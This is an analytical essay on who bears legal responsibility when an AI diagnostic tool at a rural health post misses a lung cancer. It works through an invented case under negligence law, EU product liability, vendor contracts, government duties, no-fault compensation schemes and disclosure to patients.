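That is a good argument against requiring a huge trial before any use, but it doesn't justify skipping monitoring. FDA is considering accepting more uncertainty before launch in return for more monitoring afterwards. This compromise could work in a hospital, where scans and biopsies eventually expose many mistakes. According to Innolitics, the monitoring options in the discussion paper are to repeat the benchmark tests, have clinicians review a sample of real cases, and watch for changes in performance.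 None of these necessarily involves testing a patient, so in a rural clinic they would leave most missed cancers hidden. The compromise would be fair there only if it included confirmed diagnoses for a random sample of patients, and if the developer or funder paid for the tests. Someone independent would also have to judge the results. PATH reports that many health ministries lack the expertise to do this and often leave decisions about AI tools to outside partners.

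## Who answers for harm when the right test could not be done

Testing random patients can show how many cancers a tool misses, but it does not help a patient whose cancer has already spread. In an invented case, a 60-year-old farmer comes to a rural health post with a three-week cough, a fever and a pain in his side. He has smoked since his teens and has lost some weight. The only health worker there has a three-year diploma. She types his symptoms and history into the post's decision-support tool, which suggests pneumonia and an antibiotic and doesn't mention cancer. The nearest X-ray machine is 60 kilometres away. She gives him the antibiotic and sends him home without a return date. He feels a little better and goes back to work. Seven months later, a hospital finds lung cancer that is too advanced to cure.

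No court appears to have decided a case like this, although many lower-court judgments go unreported. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports few precedents even in radiology, where AI is widely used. In July, the Israeli news site ynet (2026) reported that a Florida man is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT played down his symptoms and told him to stay at home before he had a life-threatening blood clot in the lung. But he consulted the chatbot directly, not through a clinician. The farmer's lawyer would have to argue from the ordinary law of negligence and product liability.

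### Negligence without an X-ray machine

To win a negligence claim, the farmer has to prove that the defendant owed him a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and so caused him harm. The health worker owed him a duty once she took him on as a patient, but the other two elements are harder to prove.

The standard of care is what the law expects of a reasonable person in the defendant's position. Under the Bolam test, which dates from a 1957 English case, a clinician meets that standard by acting as a responsible body of people with the same skill would. Courts in Kenya, Nigeria and India have drawn on the test. They would therefore compare the health worker with other competent health workers, not with a lung specialist. English courts don't excuse inexperience, because they set the standard by the post a person fills, but a junior who asks a senior for help has often done enough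 to meet it.

Courts also take missing equipment into account. India's Supreme Court held in Jacob Mathew v State of Punjab (2005) that a doctor cannot be found negligent for failing to use equipment that was not generally available at the time. In the United States, some courts used to judge rural doctors by local custom. Mississippi's highest court replaced that rule in Hall v. Hilbun (1985) with a national standard of competence, but compared doctors only with others who had the same facilities and options.

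The farmer is therefore unlikely to win by arguing that the health worker should have taken an X-ray or should not have treated pneumonia without one. Health workers treat pneumonia without X-rays every day, and they are usually right to. He has a better claim about the steps that needed no equipment. She could have asked how much weight he had lost, recorded the diagnosis as unconfirmed, rung the hospital, and told him to come back in two weeks even if he felt better. A cough that persists after antibiotics is a reason to refer a lifelong smoker.

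Following the tool would not by itself excuse her. Lawyers Weekly's *Medical negligence in the age of AI diagnostics* argues that an Australian clinician breaches her duty if she defers to an algorithm without adequately reviewing its output. But if national guidelines told health workers to use the tool, she could argue that a responsible colleague would have done the same.

### Would referral have saved him?

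In most common-law countries, a patient who sues must show a greater than 50% chance that they would have avoided the harm if the health worker had acted properly. This is difficult to prove when a test was not done, because the court has to decide what a referral would have achieved.

Suppose his chance of surviving five years is 5% without referral. The table shows what it would have been with referral, under two assumptions about how well treatment works and two about how many referred patients get it.

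| Survival with prompt treatment | If every referred patient gets treatment | If half of them do |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 22.5% |
| 80% | 80% | 42.5% |

Only the 80% figure in the middle column is above 50%. The farmer loses his case if treatment works well but half of the patients never reach it because of the fare, a broken scanner or a long queue. The same negligence could therefore lead to compensation in a town but not in a village.

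Some courts avoid this all-or-nothing result by compensating a patient for the lost chance. The Washington State case of Herskovits v. Group Health (1983) also concerned a late diagnosis of lung cancer, which had cut a man's chance of survival from 39% to 25%. The court let the claim go ahead even though he would probably have died anyway. In Gregg v Scott (2005), Britain's House of Lords rejected a claim for a fall in a patient's chances from 42% to 25%. Kenyan courts may follow English decisions but don't have to.

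If the farmer's chance fell from 22.5% to 5%, he lost 17.5 percentage points. A court that awarded damages in proportion to that loss would give him $3,500 of a full award of $20,000. Even a court that followed Gregg v Scott might award damages for extra months of pain if he could show that earlier treatment would have prevented them.

### The health worker, her supervisor and the clinic

If the farmer sued the health worker, he would need evidence that she fell below the standard for her post, most likely by not arranging follow-up, and that this harmed him. Her notes and the tool's log would be the main evidence. She probably could not pay much even if she lost.

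To hold a supervising doctor liable, the farmer would have to prove that the doctor was at fault, such as by not answering her call, never reviewing her cases despite agreeing to, or telling her to treat every cough this way. Being senior to her does not by itself make the doctor liable.

Suing the clinic is usually more useful than suing the clinician. As her employer, the clinic has to pay for negligence in the course of her work, so the farmer only has to prove his case against her. He could also argue that the clinic itself was negligent if it bought a tool without checking how it handled short notes, or had no system for recalling patients. In Nigeria, such claims are most often made against the doctor, nurse or hospital, according to Mondaq's *When machines fail*.

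Whom a patient can sue, and in which court, depends on the country and the type of clinic. At many federally funded health centres in rural America, patients sue the US government instead of the clinician, and a judge decides the case without a jury. Private rural clinics don't have this protection. In India, patients can take complaints about paid care to consumer courts, which are meant to be quicker and cheaper than ordinary courts. Patients treated at government health posts that are free to everyone generally can't use them.

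### The software vendor and the model developer

A claimant suing the vendor for negligence would have to prove that it was careless, for example by never testing the tool on patients whose notes lacked an X-ray. Outsiders can rarely see how a company tested its software. Under product liability, the claimant does not have to prove fault, only that the product was defective and caused the damage.

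The European Union has just extended this kind of liability to software through *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), which covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Products already on sale stay under the 1985 rules. Each member state must pass its own law, and some are late. Germany's new act takes effect on 9 December and also removes the old cap on damages, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. As of 4 December, Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*).

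If the farmer lived in a remote part of the EU, several provisions would help him:

- A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider foreseeable uses and the needs of the intended users, so a tool sold to health workers with three years' training has to be safe in their hands.
- The vendor can't reduce what it owes him by blaming the health worker, and no contract can exclude its liability to him.
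- If he presents a plausible case, the court can order the vendor to disclose evidence. If the vendor fails to, the court must presume that the tool was defective.
- The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and he shows that it is likely. The vendor can try to rebut this.

The European Parliament and Council's preamble to the directive (2024) adds that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. An on-screen warning to consult a doctor would therefore not protect the vendor, and it would be nearly useless at a post with no doctor. The preamble also allows a court to find a product defective if it becomes unsafe when the internet connection fails.

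The farmer would still have to show that this tool was defective, and one wrong suggestion doesn't prove that, since pneumonia may well have been the most likely diagnosis. His stronger argument is that the tool didn't mention cancer. An expert could run the same note through the same version 100 times. If 97 replies left out cancer, the vendor could hardly call the omission in his case a fluke. This test is possible only if someone has kept the version, the prompt and the note.

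The vendor might reply that its tool supplied only information, which the preamble excludes from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a woman who had followed a newspaper's health tip. The article said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours when it should have said minutes, but the court held that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The preamble, however, lists AI systems among products and treats their providers as manufacturers. How courts will treat incorrect advice from such a system is still uncertain.

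The presumptions may not help him prove causation either. That is hard partly because nobody knows how large the tumour was in the first month or whether he would have reached a hospital, and neither unknown has much to do with the complexity of AI.

The developer of the underlying model counts as the maker of a component. To win a claim against the developer, the farmer would have to show that the model itself was defective and made the tool defective. The developer is not liable if the fault lay in the vendor's design or instructions, such as a prompt telling the model to name only one diagnosis. If the health worker had used a general chatbot on her own phone, there would be no separate vendor, and the dispute would be over whether the developer should have foreseen that use.

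A clinic company that builds its own tool, as Penda did, would be a manufacturer under the EU directive, whose definition includes people who develop products for their own use. An updated tool may also count as a new product if the new model changes its risks in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee. A tool sold in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules if it is updated this way in 2027.

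The directive covers only products supplied in the EU, so it does not help a farmer in Kenya. Kenya has no AI statute in force. Its Artificial Intelligence Bill had a first reading in the Senate on 2 April 2026, according to Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026), and analysts cited in Mwanaspoti's *Why gaps in AI Bill could expose Kenya to data exploitation risks* think it leaves gaps on liability. The farmer would probably have to prove fault against a foreign company whose records are abroad. India's Consumer Protection Act of 2019 has product liability rules, but it defines a product as something solid, liquid or gaseous, which fits software badly.

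In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed, at least for defects in the app's design. A vendor of medical software might argue that it needed to warn only the clinician, as is generally true for makers of prescription drugs. That defence is weaker if the clinician lacks the training to act on the warning.

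### What the contract covers

The vendor's contract affects who ends up paying for the harm, even though the farmer never signed it. Software vendors commonly disclaim any promise that their output is accurate and cap their liability at what the customer paid in the previous year. At 4 cents a visit, which is what Penda's model cost, a clinic with 9,000 visits a year would have paid $360. If the clinic had to compensate the farmer and then sought the money from the vendor, it might recover no more than $360.

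Some contracts also require the customer to have a qualified professional review every answer. A health worker running a post alone might unknowingly break that condition every day. Before buying, a clinic or ministry should ask who counts as qualified, how long the vendor keeps its logs, and who can obtain them. PATH reports that a Nigerian hotline stored its consultations on cloud systems that outside partners managed, so a patient there could have trouble getting the evidence.

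### The health ministry

The farmer might mainly blame the government for leaving a district without an X-ray machine, but courts are reluctant to decide how a ministry should spend its budget. In 1997, South Africa's Constitutional Court refused to order dialysis for a man with kidney failure whom a state hospital had turned away under its rationing rules.

Governments sometimes lose such cases. In 1996 India's Supreme Court awarded compensation to a man with a head injury after several government hospitals in and around Calcutta failed to admit him. It held that lack of money did not excuse the state from providing emergency care. Kenya's constitution gives everyone a right to the highest attainable standard of health. A government that says it can't afford to meet this right must show that it lacks the resources, but a court may not overrule its spending just because the judges would have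 chosen differently. County governments run most public clinics in Kenya, so the county might be the defendant.

Lung cancer is not an emergency, so the farmer would struggle to win a claim over the missing X-ray. He could have a stronger claim if the ministry had required health workers to use this tool and had never checked how it performed without an X-ray. He would then be challenging how officials carried out a decision, which courts are more willing to examine than the size of a budget.

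### If the health worker had rejected good advice

If the tool had listed lung cancer and recommended referral, but the health worker had ignored it and treated pneumonia, the farmer would have no case against the vendor. He would have a stronger case against the health worker, because the log would contain a written warning.

Experiments with mock juries suggest that missing something an AI flagged could hurt a doctor in court. In one imaginary lawsuit, a radiologist missed a lung cancer on a CT scan and the patient died. When an AI had flagged the cancer, 78.7% of participants sided with the patient, more than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist. In a similar case about a brain bleed, 72.9% did. Bettelheim reports that fewer jurors ruled against the doctor when they were told how often the AI was wrong.

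These jurors were American, and they were judging a specialist who had the scan in front of him. In Kenya, Nigeria and India, a judge would decide without a jury. But a judge also knows the outcome, and records like Penda's contain so many unresolved red alerts that a lawyer would often find a warning someone had set aside. The defence would need the tool's false alarm rate, which the clinic can supply only if it has measured it.

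The health worker would be in a harder position if the tool contradicted official guidance. PATH reports that this question came up during pilots in Rwanda: who is accountable when a model's recommendation conflicts with the national referral protocol? A health worker who follows the protocol can at least point to accepted practice. If she departs from it, she should record why.

### If the farmer could not afford to go

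Suppose instead that the health worker agreed with the tool and told the farmer to go for an X-ray, but he couldn't pay for the journey. She has probably met the standard of care for the referral itself. She still has to explain what the X-ray is for and what might happen without it, and to look for something he can manage, such as a sputum test by courier, a seat in a vehicle already going to the hospital, or a return visit in two weeks. If she writes only "patient declined referral", anyone who reads the record will think he chose not to go.

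The vendor has a good defence, because the advice was medically right. It is hard to call a recommendation defective for being unaffordable unless the vendor promised advice suited to local conditions. That leaves the state, and the farmer's claim against it is weak for the reasons already given. It may well be that nobody was negligent, in which case only a no-fault scheme could compensate him.

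### Should the clinician keep full responsibility?

Regulators and suppliers often state that clinicians remain responsible whatever software they use. Lawyers Weekly describes Australian guidance from August 2024 as taking this position. Medical Protection's *How to adopt AI responsibly in your clinical practice* similarly advises South African clinicians to treat AI as support, not as a replacement for their judgement.

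There are good reasons to hold the clinician responsible. The patient knows whom to ask, and no one can avoid responsibility by blaming the software. The clinician has also met the patient, so she can adapt the software's advice if, for example, she sees that a farmer is breathless after crossing the room or learns that he will not travel during the harvest. She would have less reason to look for such details and act on them if she could pass all responsibility to the software.

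The case against the rule is strongest in a rural post. The health worker had no way to discover that the tool was wrong about the farmer, and even trained doctors miss many of a model's errors. She didn't choose the tool, write its prompt or decide where to put the X-ray machine. She also has the least training and probably the least money of anyone involved. Johns Hopkins researchers quoted by Bettelheim wrote that responsibility "unduly shifts to the human operator" because people think the operator controls the technology.

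Marks & Clerk's *Doctors, bots and the buck* quotes a warning from Medical Protection that clinicians may face a negligence claim for either rejecting correct advice or following wrong advice. The predictable response is to refer every patient, including those who don't need to make the journey.

It would be fairer to divide responsibility according to what each party could have checked. The health worker should answer for the history, the examination, the dose and the return date, all of which she controls. If only an unavailable test could have exposed an error, whoever decided that the tool was suitable for a post without that test should answer for it. That will usually be the vendor, the clinic or the ministry.

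### Other ways to share the cost

In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' group, called for laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products used as intended injure patients (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs' AI angst*). It wants hospitals, insurers and technology companies to be held responsible for harmful errors when they require clinicians to use a particular product, and AI companies to carry adequate insurance. The AMA represents the physicians who would benefit, but the proposal would put the cost on organisations that can test a tool or refuse to buy it.

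Counsel's *AI new frontiers in clinical negligence* argues that health institutions should be liable without proof of fault, since they already pay for their employees' mistakes and can get insurance more easily than a patient can trace an error. This would suit a large hospital group, but a village health post without insurance could go bankrupt after one award of damages, or stop using the tool.

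A vendor can instead promise to pay the clinic's losses from faulty output (an indemnity). This is the simplest change, because a big buyer such as a ministry or the Horizon 1000 programme could demand it without any new law. But an indemnity is worth only as much as the vendor's assets and insurance, and the vendor will probably exclude uses outside its instructions. The farmer also still has to win his case before the clinic has a loss for the vendor to pay.

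Under a no-fault scheme, the patient would only have to show that he suffered a kind of harm the scheme covers. New Zealand has compensated injuries from medical treatment this way for decades, and a missed diagnosis can qualify. But its law excludes injuries due solely to a decision about allocating resources. A rural scheme that copied this exclusion could turn away the patients it would most need to cover, those harmed because there was no X-ray machine.

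During the COVID-19 pandemic, a no-fault programme funded by a small levy on each dose covered serious vaccine injuries in 92 low- and middle-income countries. A similar scheme for decision support could charge a levy on each visit. If one patient in 10,000 qualified and received $5,000, the levy would be 50 cents before administrative costs, more than 12 times what Penda paid per visit for its model. The scheme would also have to decide which late cancer diagnoses the tool had caused, which is harder than linking an allergic reaction to an injection given an hour earlier.

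A safe harbour protects a clinician from liability as long as she stays within set limits. For a rural post, these could be the commitments in its safety argument, including a return date for any patient whose diagnosis was not confirmed by a test. The protection should not cover recklessness. The farmer's health worker would not be protected because she set no return date, which seems right, since she could have avoided that mistake. But when a clinician is protected, the patient bears the loss unless a vendor, insurer or public fund pays instead.

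In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules in October 2026, while the centre-right opposed more regulation (Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). WHO (2026) warned in a November policy brief that uncertainty about who is responsible may leave gaps in accountability, and that complex AI can make fault and causation hard for patients to prove.

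All these arrangements depend on the injured patient making a claim. The farmer may not know that the health worker used a tool or that anyone missed anything, and a lawyer could cost him more than he would win. Agyei (2026), writing from a teaching hospital in Ghana, proposes in *Beyond the algorithm* that whoever runs a clinical AI system should set out in advance how to investigate incidents, inform patients and offer redress. A district office that investigates complaints for free might help a rural patient more than a right to sue.

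### What to tell the patient

Some places already legally require clinicians to tell patients about the software. A Texas law in effect since September 2025 requires health practitioners who use AI in diagnosis to disclose it. Kenya's Health Act of 2017 doesn't mention AI, but it requires health workers to explain a patient's condition and the tests and treatments generally available, with their risks and costs, and where possible to do so in a language the patient understands.

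The farmer should know that a computer program helped with his diagnosis, but one sentence is enough to tell him. Knowing this would not have changed what he did next. He most needed to hear that the diagnosis was a guess, what else it could be, and which test would settle it. The health worker could have told him, "This is probably pneumonia, but I can't be sure without an X-ray. Come back in two weeks, even if you feel better, because a cough that stays can be something more serious." She could also have told him where the X-ray machine was and roughly what the trip would cost, and asked him to repeat the plan in his own words.

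Such a conversation should not be used to obtain a waiver. If the health post asks the patient to sign a form accepting that the program may be wrong, he takes on a risk that he can judge even less well than the health worker can. In a district with one clinic, he also can't go elsewhere.

When the hospital finds the cancer, someone should tell the patient that the first diagnosis was wrong and that a tool had suggested it. The clinic should keep the clinical note, the tool's reply and a record of the model version, and report the case to the vendor and to other clinics that use the same tool. Many clinics will fear being sued if they are open about the error, but if they stay silent, the tool may give the same wrong answer for another smoker with a cough.
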